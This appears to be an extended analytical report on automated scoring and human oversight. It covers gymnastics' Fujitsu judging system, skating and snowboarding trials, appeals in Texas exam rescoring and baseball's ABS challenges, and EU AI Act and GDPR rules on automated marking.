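Dir.bg's *AI влиза сериозно в гимнастиката, за да ограничи субективните съдийски оценки* and some other reports described Rotterdam as the system's first use. Others, such as Kommersant's *По телам их узнаете их*, reported that judges there had its data on all ten apparatus for the first time. The history in World Gymnastics' *Judging Support System (JSS)* contradicts the first claim and shows that the second needs qualifying.

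| World championships | Apparatus covered | Officials with access |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, Stuttgart | Pommel horse, rings, men's and women's vault | Superior jury |
| 2021, Kitakyushu | Balance beam added, making five | Superior jury |
| 2022, Liverpool | Horizontal bar and uneven bars added | Superior jury |
| 2023, Antwerp | Parallel bars and both floor events added, making ten | Superior jury |
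| 2025, Jakarta | All ten | Superior jury; supervisors in a trial on two apparatus |
| 2026, Rotterdam | All ten | Superior jury; supervisors on all ten |

The superior jury oversees the whole competition. In 2019 it could consult JSS in two situations, according to *Fujitsu video analysis at Worlds* (2019). One was an inquiry, which is gymnastics' form of challenge. The other was a blocked score, which officials hold back for review before publishing. JSS supplemented the video replay system the jury already had for such cases. The jury could consult JSS in the same two situations in 2023, when JSS first covered all ten apparatus.

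The new step in Rotterdam was giving the analyses to the supervisors, who oversee the judging on each apparatus. World Gymnastics listed this as a plan before the event, and The Athletic confirmed in its report on the event that the supervisors for all ten apparatus had access.

The 2019 arrangement combined escalation with challenge, in the terms used for exams. The judges formed their opinion before the machine's measurement came in, so the measurement could not anchor them, although it could still influence the superior jury. A supervisor with JSS at hand may see its reading of any routine, including one that nobody has questioned. Raising that reading while the D-panel is still deciding may pull the panel's judgement towards the machine's. If the panel has settled on an element before the supervisor sees the analysis, the arrangement resembles blind first marking.

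World Gymnastics states that JSS makes no official decisions, but the federation tested automatic calculation of vault difficulty scores at an event in Tokyo in 2020, so the software can produce a suggested mark as well as an angle. At Rotterdam, E-panel judges also had a separate tool, Real Time Judging, which let them record deductions quickly but left the judgement to them.

### Ellie Black's vault

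Ellie Black, a Canadian who has competed at ten world championships, performs a vault in which she springs off the table from her hands, then does a forward somersault with a full twist. She intends the somersault to be a layout, with her body stretched. In both the qualifying round and the final in Rotterdam, the judges credited her with a pike, in which the body is folded at the hips. According to EssentiallySports' *10-Time World Team Gymnast Leaves Frustrated After Judging Takes Away Medal*, each downgrade lowered her score by 0.6 points.

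The piked version is worth 4.40 in FIG's *2025–2028 Code of Points*, so a loss of 0.6 implies that the layout is worth 5.0. Black did not accept that her vault was a pike. The day before, she had watched her vaults from the 2024 Olympics, where the judges had credited a layout, and she thought the new ones were better.

Black linked the downgrade to JSS. She said that officials had changed how they judged layouts under the current Code, and that she knew they were using the Fujitsu system to measure hip angle. The federation does not appear to have confirmed her account or published its own explanation.

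The closest thing to an official explanation is in the February newsletter, where the women's technical committee clarified the rule for a different skill, a double layout dismount from the uneven bars. The gymnast must stay stretched for most of the somersault from the moment her body is horizontal, stomach down, until she is upside down. If she does not, the judges credit a pike. A similar approach to vault could explain the decision about Black. But the loss on bars is much smaller, only 0.1, because the dismount falls from a D to a C.

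Black argued that the judges should have credited the layout and deducted points for form. Such deductions exist. British Gymnastics' *Vault help sheet* (2024), written for the current Code, lists faults in body alignment and failure to hold the stretched position ("piking too early"). British Gymnastics' *Vault Deductions chart* (2024) sets the alignment deduction for a stretched somersault with a twist at 0.1 or 0.3.

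The choice between a downgrade and a deduction may have decided a medal. A gymnast's result in the vault final is the average of two vaults, so a difference of 0.6 on one vault changes the result by 0.3. EssentiallySports gives Black's average as 13.933, which put her sixth. AP's *Newly minted all-around champ Skye Blakely adds two more medals* gives the medallists' scores as 14.666, 14.233 and 14.166. The table shows what Black would have scored under different decisions.

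| How the judges treat the vault | Black's average | Compared with the medals |
|---|---|---|
| Pike, as in Rotterdam | 13.933 | Sixth place |
| Layout, no further deduction | 14.233 | Level with silver |
| Layout, a further 0.1 off for alignment | 14.183 | Just above bronze |
| Layout, a further 0.3 off for alignment | 14.083 | Below bronze |

These results are uncertain. EssentiallySports also gives 13.933 as her qualifying score, so one of the two figures may be a mistake, and the calculation leaves out any deduction for piking too early. Even so, it shows that Black might not have won a medal under the rule she prefers.

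*AI-Assisted Gymnastics Judging Could Be Coming to LA 2028 Olympics* (Bermudez) quotes two men who had similar complaints about their vault final. Yulo expected a value of 5.6 for a piked vault and received 5.2. Harry Hepworth of Britain, who did the same vault, said he had bent his legs on the last half twist to prepare for a safe landing and that "the AI detection system" had classified it as a tuck. Losing 0.4 on one vault lowers the two-vault average by 0.2. SunStar reports that Yulo finished with 13.833, and the bronze medallist scored 14.366, so Yulo would have missed a medal even without the downgrade. Hepworth thought he had finished a few places lower because of his.

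### How a measurement can change the standard

The rule for the bars dismount contains two quantities. One is the share of the movement during which the gymnast must stay stretched, which the committee sets at a majority. The other is how straight the hips must be to count as stretched, and the newsletter gives no angle. A judge watching at full speed settles both by eye. Software needs a number for each:

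share held = (frames with hip angle at or above the limit) / (all frames in the phase)

Suppose the relevant phase of a vault lasts 24 frames, and the gymnast's hips are at 150° or more in 13 of them and at 155° or more in 11. With a limit of 150°, she holds the position for 54% of the phase and is credited with a layout. With a limit of 155°, she holds it for 46% and is credited with a pike. No judge could see this difference reliably, but on Black's vault it would be worth 0.6 points.

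Before machines measured joint angles, gymnasts trained for the standard that judges applied in practice. If most judges credited a layout with slightly bent hips, and the execution panel (E-panel) deducted 0.1 or 0.3 points for the bend, then that was what counted as a layout in competition, whatever the rulebook might imply. An official who can see the exact angle will find it harder to credit a layout that narrowly fails the definition, so more gymnasts can fail even if the written rule stays the same.

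Making an official responsible for the score offers little protection here. If JSS misplaces a knee, the official can look at the video and ignore the reading. But JSS may measure a slightly bent hip correctly. To overrule it, the official would have to reject an accurate number in favour of an older, unwritten tolerance, and defend that choice to the gymnasts who stayed straight. The official would also have no evidence like the Greek teachers' checklist, which showed that the suggested mark was wrong.

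The stricter standard may also be fairer. If judges credit a bent body as a layout, a gymnast who keeps hers straight gains no advantage, and the E-panel may also miss the difference. World Gymnastics developed JSS so that judges everywhere would apply the Code in the same way. In FIG's August 2025 newsletter, *MAG NLT#01*, the men's technical committee also named digital technology as a way to make scores fairer.

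The objection is partly about the lack of warning. McCharles complains that judges in Rotterdam downgraded layouts and pikes that had kept their value weeks or months earlier, which he calls unethical and unfair. He admits he is assuming that the software was the cause. In *Summing-up Apparatus Finals* (2026), he blames the women's technical committee for Black's downgrade and finds several faults in the Code itself. These explanations are compatible, since a vague or badly designed rule may do little harm until somebody applies it with exact measurements.

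World Gymnastics could test how much the software contributed by asking international judges to score recordings of the disputed vaults and showing the hip angles to only half of the judges. If that half called more pikes than the other, the measurements would be changing decisions. World Gymnastics could also run JSS on recordings from earlier competitions to see how many vaults would have lost value under the Rotterdam standard. This would be most useful before a new limit takes effect, because gymnasts could then train for it.

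The software also affects the written standard. World Gymnastics uses JSS data to develop its Element Recognition Criteria, the detailed conditions for crediting an element. This can make vague rules clearer, but it may favour conditions that cameras measure easily, such as an angle, over those that matter to coaches, such as whether a landing is safe. In *Fujitsu devaluing Body Position* (2026), McCharles points out that gymnasts have to bend their knees to land, and asks whether the federation should change how much of the flight they must hold a position for. Only people can decide that, and they need to do so before the competition rather than while reviewing a score.

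### Critics, supporters and the plan for no judges

Hardy Fink, who qualified as an international men's judge at 21, attended the Rotterdam championships and was concerned by how officials used JSS there. McCharles reports in *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026) that Fink's long list of concerns and suggested improvements has gone to the federation's decision-makers. Fink wants the system to fit World Gymnastics' own goals and values. He therefore accepts that it may have a place in judging, as does McCharles, who describes himself as a supporter of the experiment and would like computers to take over whatever they measure better than people.

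Watanabe told The Athletic, "Our dream is to have no judges, only computers and AI awarding scores." He wants to avoid mistakes and disputes such as the one over Jordan Chiles's floor score at the 2024 Olympics, and he thinks spectators often cannot tell how judges arrived at a score. He accepts that people would still have to set the rules and deal with exceptional situations.

With that concession, people would still have to decide what a new element is worth, whether a faulty mat justifies a second attempt and where a layout ends. Watanabe's plan would remove the panel that applies the rules to each routine, but it would give the people who write the rules more influence, because no judge would be there to soften the effect of a badly chosen limit.

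He hopes to use JSS at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles and says that talks are advanced. He also tried to introduce it at the Tokyo and Paris Games. According to Kommersant, a commercial conflict prevented this, because the watchmaker Omega has an exclusive contract with the International Olympic Committee for timing and scoring until 2032.

People who work in the sport tend to see both uses and limits in JSS. Johanna Gratt, an Austrian judge who took part in the Rotterdam event, thought it could help settle difficult decisions but still needed refinement and occasional human correction. Kim Tanskanen, an elite coach from Finland, wants to keep a little subjectivity because removing all of it would take away the fun and excitement. Allen, Fenton and Parry, in *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring System Implementation* (2021), interviewed coaches, judges, journalists and gymnasts when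 the system was new. The interviewees recognised the problems with human judging found in earlier research, which includes evidence that a judge's experience can affect a gymnast's score. Returning to judging by eye alone would therefore have drawbacks too.

Willem Standaert of the University of Liège, who has co-written research on AI-assisted gymnastics judging, thinks the system may be too exact. He says a judge sees a straight leg where the computer measures 179°. The federation can set the software to count anything above 170° as straight, but somebody has to choose that threshold, and a gymnast measured at 169° will then have a complaint that would never have arisen when judges called the leg straight by eye.

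Standaert also worries about where future experts will come from. Experienced judges train and mentor newer ones, and this training would weaken if computers replaced the panels. The people who handle the exceptional situations Watanabe describes would need the judgement that judges now develop by scoring thousands of ordinary routines.

Greater transparency might help gymnasts accept the results. At a demonstration in Rotterdam, the system displayed a routine by the all-around champion, Skye Blakely, next to a three-dimensional model that viewers could pause and rotate. If the federation published the same display for a disputed vault, with the hip angle in every frame and the limit that applied, Black could check whether her hips had bent too far and too early. She would then know what the dispute was about, though she might still object to the limit.

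### Rotation and edges in figure skating

The International Skating Union has been working towards using cameras to measure how far a skater rotates in a jump and which edge of the blade she takes off from. This is meant to let judges pay more attention to artistry. Skating already divides these tasks between two panels. A technical panel uses video replay to identify each jump and check its rotation and edge. A separate panel of judges grades how well the skater performed each element and gives marks for composition, presentation and skating skills.

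The rules on rotation have more steps than the choice between a layout and a pike. In the 2025–26 season, a triple Lutz, a jump with three turns in the air, had these values.

| Rotation missing on landing | Base value |
|---|---|
| Less than a quarter turn | 5.90 |
| A quarter turn | 5.90, with a lower grade for quality |
| More than a quarter but less than half a turn | 4.72 |
| Half a turn or more | 2.10, the value of a double Lutz |

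A camera would make the second row hard to apply. The technical panel uses that row for jumps that appear to land on the quarter mark, which in practice covers a small range on either side of 90°. Hardly any jump would measure exactly 90.0°, so the union would have to state the range, say from 85° to 95°. Otherwise nearly all the borderline jumps would move into the rows above and below, and those that moved down would lose 1.18 points of base value. As with Black's vault, accurate measurement would force officials to define a tolerance that the technical panel had applied by eye.

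Scoring in steps limits the damage from small errors if the first step is small. Gymnastics could apply this by giving a nearly straight vault a value between the pike and the layout, for example 4.7 instead of 4.4 or 5.0. An error of one degree at either limit would then change the value by 0.3 rather than 0.6. However, there would be two limits to argue about, and more vaults would lie close to one of them.

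### Whether technique and artistry can be separated

McCharles proposes the same division of labour for gymnastics in *Watanabe* (2026). Computers would handle height, distance, alignment and angles, and people would judge artistry and appeal to the crowd. On vault this would leave people little to do, since the Code gives no marks for artistry there. They would have more to judge on women's floor exercise, where choreography, expression and use of music also count.

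A rulebook can score artistry separately from execution. In aerobic gymnastics, which the same federation governs, artistry has its own mark out of 10, the execution mark starts at 10 and falls with each error, and the difficulty mark starts at 0 and rises, according to World Gymnastics' *8.3 Scoring* (2025). In women's artistic gymnastics, judges instead deduct points for weak artistry from the execution score, so the E-panel has to watch for both bent knees and musical expression in the same routine. Having a computer check for bent knees would free some of the panel's attention.

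Separate marks may still measure some of the same things. One fan argues in a forum discussion, *FIG and Fujitsu discuss "Judging Support System"*, that technique should support artistry and that artistry should partly flow from great technique. For example, a gymnast's leap looks weightless partly because of its height and the width of the split. The computer can measure both, and a judge who admires the leap is responding to both, so the gymnast may receive credit for them twice.

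Artistry and technique overlap in skating's rules. One of the marks that judges would keep, skating skills, covers the control of edges and speed, which cameras can also measure. The union also limits the marks for composition, presentation and skating skills when a programme contains a fall or serious error, which would be unnecessary if artistry were fully independent of technique.

Skaters perform the same programme many times in a season, so comparing their marks can partly test whether judges let missed jumps affect the composition mark. The choreography and music hardly change, so that mark should stay about the same even when the skater misses jumps. Suppose a skater gets 8.50 for composition after a clean performance and 7.75 after two falls. Unless she left out choreography to recover, the judges probably let the falls lower a mark that should not depend on them. A lower presentation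 mark would be easier to defend, because a fall interrupts the performance and may shake the skater's confidence. The comparison would work less well for floor exercise, because judges do not publish a separate artistry mark.

This test could also show whether cameras help. If judges who no longer had to watch for technical faults gave more consistent composition marks to the same programme, dividing the work would have improved their judgement. If their marks still depended on the jumps, they would be scoring technique a second time. As in blind first marking, judges would need to give their artistry marks before seeing the computer's results.

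Only some parts of a performance can be judged separately from the rest. The number of turns in a jump does not depend on whether the jump suited the music, so a federation can let a computer count them without much loss, provided that it chooses the limits openly. How well the jump suited the music may well depend on its height, timing and landing, which are also technical. A computer could report those measurements, but a person would still have to watch the performance as a whole.

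Judges of halfpipe snowboarding score a run on overall impression, weighing its height, difficulty, variety and execution together rather than separately, and no code fixes the value of every trick. At the X Games in Aspen in January 2025, organisers tried an AI judge alongside the human panel in the men's SuperPipe event. Its scores did not count, which made this a safe way to begin. But without a detailed code, the main standard for the AI's scores is agreement with the human judges, and a single final has too few riders to measure that well. A new trick is the hardest test for the AI because it has no past scores, and the human judges also have to decide what it is worth.

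## Appeals and challenges by the person evaluated

People who challenge a result may know things the institution doesn't. For example, a teacher who has read a student's work all year can often tell when a mark looks wrong. But appeals don't correct errors in results that nobody challenges.

### Choices in the design

A challenge system needs rules on who may request a review, how soon, on what evidence, and with what fee or penalty. It also needs rules on who conducts the review and whether the result can get worse. Texas and Major League Baseball (MLB) have very different rules. The Texas rules come mainly from the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, and the baseball rules from MLB's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026).

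| Choice | Texas reading tests | Baseball's ball and strike calls |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The school district, for itself or for a parent | The batter, pitcher or catcher, without help |
| Time allowed | Two weeks, for the December 2025 tests | About two seconds |
| Cost | $50 a test, unless the score rises | One of the team's two challenges, unless the call changes |
| Evidence | A request form, with no argument about the essay | The player's own view of the pitch |
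| Second look | A human scorer | A tracking system |
| Can the challenger end up worse off? | No | Only by losing the challenge |

An appeal should go to a new person who can't see the first mark, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. Running the same marking engine again would probably repeat any error it made.

The rule on falling marks is harder to settle. Suppose that the first and second marks each miss the deserved mark by independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ. If the student keeps the higher mark, she ends up above the mark she deserves by an average of

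σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ

If marking errors have a standard deviation of two marks, a student who can keep the higher of two independent marks gains about 1.1 marks on average by asking for a review, even if she had no reason to doubt the first mark. Letting the second mark replace the first removes this bonus, but it also deters students who are probably right but can't risk losing a grade. An institution that never lowers a mark on review, like Texas, should make asking free and easy, or the bonus will go to the students who can afford to ask.

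When results are ranked, moving one person up on appeal moves someone else down. An Olympic final has only one bronze medal, so an athlete who gains it on appeal takes it from another athlete. In Texas, by contrast, a student's essay can gain two points without lowering any other student's grade.

### The Jordan Chiles inquiry

Jordan Chiles of the United States competed last in the floor final at the Paris Olympics on 5 August 2024. The judges gave her 13.666, which put her fifth. Her coach, Cecile Landi, made an inquiry about the difficulty score, and the superior jury added a tenth of a point. That raised Chiles to 13.766, and she took the bronze medal ahead of Ana Maria Bărbosu of Romania, who had 13.700.

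The Romanian federation and two of its gymnasts appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which had a panel at the Games to settle disputes quickly. The rules allow one minute for an inquiry after the score appears. According to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Awarding of the bronze medal in the women's artistic gymnastics floor exercise* (2026), the panel ruled on 10 August that Landi had taken one minute and four seconds. It restored the 13.666 because the inquiry was late, and Bărbosu received the medal. The panel did not decide whether the routine deserved the extra tenth.

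The other Romanian gymnast, Sabrina Maneca-Voinea, had lost 0.1 for stepping out of bounds. She scored 13.700, the same as Bărbosu, and ranked below her on a tie-break. Without the penalty she would have scored 13.800, more than Chiles's raised score. She said she had stayed inside the lines, but she had not contested the penalty at the competition. The panel refused to examine it under the "field of play" doctrine, which keeps courts from second-guessing judges' decisions about a performance. The doctrine did not protect the jury's decision on Chiles, because the panel treated the deadline as a legal rule.

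The Swiss court, which hears appeals against CAS rulings, sent Chiles's case back to the same panel in January 2026. A documentary crew filming the final had recorded Landi at the inquiry desk. Sportlegis' *The Jordan Chiles CAS Award from the Paris Olympics* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that Chiles and her federation did not know during the original case that the footage existed. Because of a notification error, they had learned of the case only on 9 August, the day before the ruling. The Swiss judges decided only that the recording could change the outcome, not whether Landi had asked in time.

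CBS News estimated in *Gymnast Jordan Chiles granted appeal in Olympic bronze medal ruling* that the new review would take at least a year. Field Level Media's *Jordan Chiles to resume competing, eyes 2028 Olympics* (2026) reported that Chiles was still awaiting a ruling in early September. On 6 November, BIN 1230's *Gymnast Awarded Jordan Chiles' Olympic Bronze Suspended Two Years* (2026) described her as still fighting for the medal. Bărbosu's two-year suspension, for three violations of the anti-doping rule on reporting her whereabouts, is separate from the inquiry.

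A short deadline makes sense when a medal ceremony is about to begin, but an official has to enforce it at the time. The Swiss court found "gross negligence" by the gymnastics federation, which had no system for checking that inquiries arrived within the minute. If an official had timed the request and refused it, Chiles would have lost a possible tenth of a point, but nobody would have had to return a medal. An exam board can avoid the problem with an online form that records the time of each request and closes at the deadline. It can also give people weeks to apply.

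### Rescoring in Texas

Texas schools have requested far more rescoring as they have learned that challenges often succeed. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) gives state figures showing that requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Human scorers raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about 21% of the requests. In 2025, according to the News-Journal, 28% of the requests had led to a change by late July, when the agency was still working through them.

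Requests tripled from 2025 to 2026, and although a smaller share succeeded, the number of corrections doubled. Many scores that a person would have raised in 2025 probably went uncorrected because nobody asked for a review.

Of the scores raised in 2026, the engine had first given 58% and people 42%. The engine's larger share doesn't show that it was the worse marker, because people gave the final score to only about 28% of answers in 2024. If that proportion has stayed similar, human scores make up a disproportionate share of the corrections. However, the human scorers had received many of the doubtful answers, which are harder to mark.

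A raised score also doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. In July 2025 an appeal court ruled against a group of districts that had sued over automated scoring. The News-Journal quotes Chief Justice Scott Brister's opinion that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is fair when the scores differ by one point, but some of the differences were much larger. In 2025 Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by at least four points on a ten-point scale. A gap that large is hard to explain as a borderline decision. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts sent back gained points, which would have been a good reason for the agency to check a random sample of the third-grade essays that nobody had challenged.

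The state has since made some rescoring automatic. Since December 2025, a student's essay has been rescored without a request or a fee if the total score is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A state law will require automatic hand rescoring of certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Students just below a boundary therefore no longer need to challenge their scores, because their essays are escalated automatically, but this does not apply to students just above one. Officials from some districts said that automatic rescoring freed up money for other requests, and one said that the district had requested rescoring for students who were two points short.

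The state can also find errors that nobody has reported. In the 2026 review of very short typed answers, which the engine had not scored, content experts decided which unexpected answers deserved credit. A correct but misspelled word could count, for example. Texas Public Radio reports that the review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores of about 1.7% of them. Roughly twice as many students gained from the review as from the 64,489 requests. An individual challenge usually helps one student, but an institution that finds a fault in the marking rules can correct every affected script.

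### Who asks, and who can afford to

In 2026, more than 250 of the about 1,200 districts and charter networks in Texas asked for rescoring. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) found that neighbouring districts around San Antonio differed greatly in their use of rescoring requests.

| District | Tests sent for rescoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North East | 0 | None |
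| Somerset | 4 | 3 scores rose |
| Northside | 60 | 3 students reached a higher performance level |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City | 597 | 144 scores changed |

Districts have their own reasons to request rescoring, because the state rates schools from A to F partly on these tests and can replace the elected board of a district whose schools keep failing. Dallas officials estimated that automatic and requested rescoring together improved the ratings of five schools. North East reviewed its students' scores and concluded that rescoring would not improve them or its schools' ratings. Northside used internal modelling to identify campuses, then sent tests from only one for rescoring. A student whose extra points would not affect a rating may get a rescore only if somebody requests it for her sake.

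The fee adds to the inequality. Dallas sent more than 5,100 reading tests in 2026 and 34% came back with higher scores, so it would have owed about $170,000 for the rest, at $50 each. A large district can decide that this is worth paying for several hundred more students to pass, or for a better rating, while a family considers only its own $50. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most students come from low-income families, told The Dallas Morning News that parents there were unlikely to risk the money. The district took the risk for them, and in 2025 seven of his students went from failing their English test to passing it.

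In an invented example, two schools each have 200 essays, 20 of which were marked too low. School A's teachers reread the essays, and the school can risk $2,000 on appeals. School B's teachers have little time to reread, and the school pays for an appeal only when it is almost certain that the mark is too low. For both schools, the second scorer corrects every wrong mark that is appealed and leaves the right ones alone.

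| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks that are too low | 20 | 20 |
| Challenges | 40 | 4 |
| Marks raised | 16 | 3 |
| Success rate | 40% | 75% |
| Fees | $1,200 | $50 |
| Low marks left uncorrected | 4 | 17 |

The two schools began with the same number of errors, and their figures differ only because of how they chose what to challenge. An official who counted challenges would think School B's essays had been marked better, since it complained a tenth as often, but one who looked at the success rate would think they had been marked worse. Challenges are also an unreliable measure of accuracy where asking is free, as it was for students in the political science courses that GPT-4 marked, because some students are more willing than others to question a mark.

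### Baseball's measured version

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the plate umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Since the 2026 season, MLB players have been able to challenge the call by tapping their cap or helmet. The Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) then shows where the pitch went, and the call stands or changes within seconds. A team keeps its challenge if it succeeds and can't challenge again after two failures, though it can get another challenge in extra innings.

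Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, an average of 4.35 a game, and 5,686 of them (54%) overturned the call, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers, who have the best view, won 59% of their challenges, compared with 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers.

Because the system tracks the other pitches too, baseball can also count the errors that nobody challenged. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* puts umpires' accuracy in 2025 at 92.83%, so about 7.2% of calls were wrong. In the first three weeks of the 2026 season, players challenged 2.6% of calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*, and 54% of those challenges succeeded. If umpires were about as accurate as the year before, then

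share of wrong calls corrected ≈ (0.026 × 0.54) / 0.072 ≈ 20%

This figure is rough because it combines two seasons and ABS may use a different strike zone from the one behind the accuracy figure. But it suggests that about four in five wrong calls stood. Counting only successful challenges would have given an umpire error rate of 1.4%.

Teams running out of challenges is only part of the reason wrong calls go unchallenged. Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, estimates how many runs a player could recover by challenging wrong calls against him while his team still has challenges. The average catcher recovered 40% of the runs available to him. Players also differ in temperament or tactics. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay, for example, came to bat 686 times without challenging a call.

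The limit on failed challenges affects both how many challenges players make and how often they succeed. When MLB tested the system in the minor leagues, games averaged 5.8 challenges when each team had three and 3.9 when each had two. There is no reason to think that umpires made about 50% more errors in the games with three. During the 2026 season, players succeeded with 61% of challenges in the first three innings, when a failure could leave them without a challenge later. In the ninth, when they had little reason to save a challenge, they challenged more often and succeeded only 40% of the time. A school that limited appeals could likewise expect a higher success rate, but more wrong marks would go unchallenged.

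### What does not carry over to marking

In baseball a machine corrects a person's decision, whereas in automated marking a person usually reviews the machine's mark, and the reviewer may have no surer way of finding the right answer. Baseball can treat the tracking system's result as final because the system measures where the ball went. MLB still had to define the strike zone. It first tried placing the zone at the front of the plate, but slow curveballs that ended up in the dirt then counted as strikes, so it moved the zone to the middle. Once the zone was fixed, the system could measure whether a pitch was inside it, but no such measurement can settle whether an essay's argument deserves a 3 or a 4.

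A catcher also sees the pitch from close behind the plate and knows the rule. A student knows what she meant to write but may not know how the marker applied the rubric or what marks other students received. To judge whether a challenge is worth making, she needs her script, the criteria and some marked examples, regardless of what explanation the law entitles her to.

South Korea's top baseball league has gone further than MLB by using a tracking system to call every pitch since 2024. The umpire hears each decision through an earpiece and announces it. Accurate calls therefore don't depend on a player's willingness to challenge or on how many challenges his team has left, but a fault in the tracking can affect every call. MLB tried full automation in the minor leagues and rejected it. Walks increased, games took longer, and players wanted to keep pitch framing, a catcher's skill in receiving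 the ball so that it looks like a strike. In a 2023 survey of players and coaches at the highest minor-league level, 60% preferred the challenge system, 24% preferred human umpires alone and 16% preferred full automation.

For essays, the Korean solution would mean making the machine's mark final, even though the machine's own errors are the ones that need correcting. The closest equivalent that would correct them is to have a person re-mark every script, which costs far more than tracking every pitch. An exam board that can't afford this can have people blind-mark a random sample of the scripts that nobody challenged. If many of the machine's marks in that sample are also wrong, the board should rescore the whole group at its own expense.

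## What law and exam rules require of human oversight

In the European Union, the AI Act regulates marking software and the institutions that use it, while data protection law regulates automated decisions about people. Exam regulators have their own rules. A supervision gate has a different effect under each. If a teacher really decides the mark, the strictest data protection rule does not apply, but the AI Act covers the software even if a teacher reviews every mark.

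### Marking under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the areas where such systems occur, and Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, quotes its four educational uses: deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Marking falls under evaluating learning outcomes.

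The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of which systems are high-risk. Software that analyses students' tests and proposes grades is high-risk if the tests count towards a final evaluation. A learning assistant is also high-risk if teachers use its progress reports to help decide end-of-year grades. A language app is not high-risk if students choose to use it for practice and earn no qualification from it.

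It is less clear whether software that marks drafts for a teacher is high-risk. Annex III lists evaluation that steers a student's learning, which could include such software, but the Commission's examples of high-risk marking all affect a final grade. Until a court or clearer guidance settles the matter, a school that buys this software would be safer treating it as high-risk.

Some tools in these areas are exempt because they do not replace or influence a person's assessment. The Commission's examples include a program that averages existing grades and one that finds unusual patterns in marks teachers have already given, so that a person can investigate. An institution that has people mark first and uses software only to find inconsistencies may therefore avoid most of the high-risk duties. The exemption is less certain if the software produces its own mark for each script, because that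 is closer to proposing a grade.

A department that turns a general chatbot into an exam marker may have more duties than one that buys a finished product. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider, with a supplier's duties as well as a user's.

### What the software and the institution must do

The high-risk duties for education apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms the new date and reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026.

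According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, suppliers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a system must also enable its overseers to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

The same list names automation bias. The supplier must enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on, such as a suggested mark. This is a modest requirement. A supplier might offer an on-screen warning as evidence of compliance, and the Greek teachers' general doubts about AI did not stop them from leaving harsh marks too low. Blind first marking would protect a reviewer more than a warning would, but Article 14 does not specifically require it.

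Under the current text of Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the institution must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* also lists training, authority and support. A teaching assistant who needs a professor's permission to change a mark arguably lacks authority. One who has two minutes for a 1,500-word essay arguably lacks support, although the article sets no minimum time. The institution can otherwise organise its staff as it likes.

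Article 86 also gives students a right to an explanation, even when a person made the final decision. The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the request goes to the institution rather than the software's supplier. The institution must explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. A teacher who has not formed a view of the essay would find it difficult to explain those elements.

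The starting date of this right is less clear. Agent Liability EU's guide gives August 2026, which was the date for the high-risk duties before the Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in another chapter, but the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying them. An institution can avoid the problem by preparing now to give explanations.

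### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to exam scripts. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them can be personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Institutions have usually relied on the second condition. They can argue that a decision is not solely automated if a person approves the result.

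The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), weakened this argument. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told OQ her score but withheld the factors and weights behind it, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the lending decisions.

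The court held that calculating the score could itself be the automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, so the score significantly affected the applicant. The lender's later involvement therefore did not take SCHUFA's scoring outside Article 22.

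The judges were also concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depended on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. The same kind of score might fall outside Article 22 if lenders treated it as a minor consideration.

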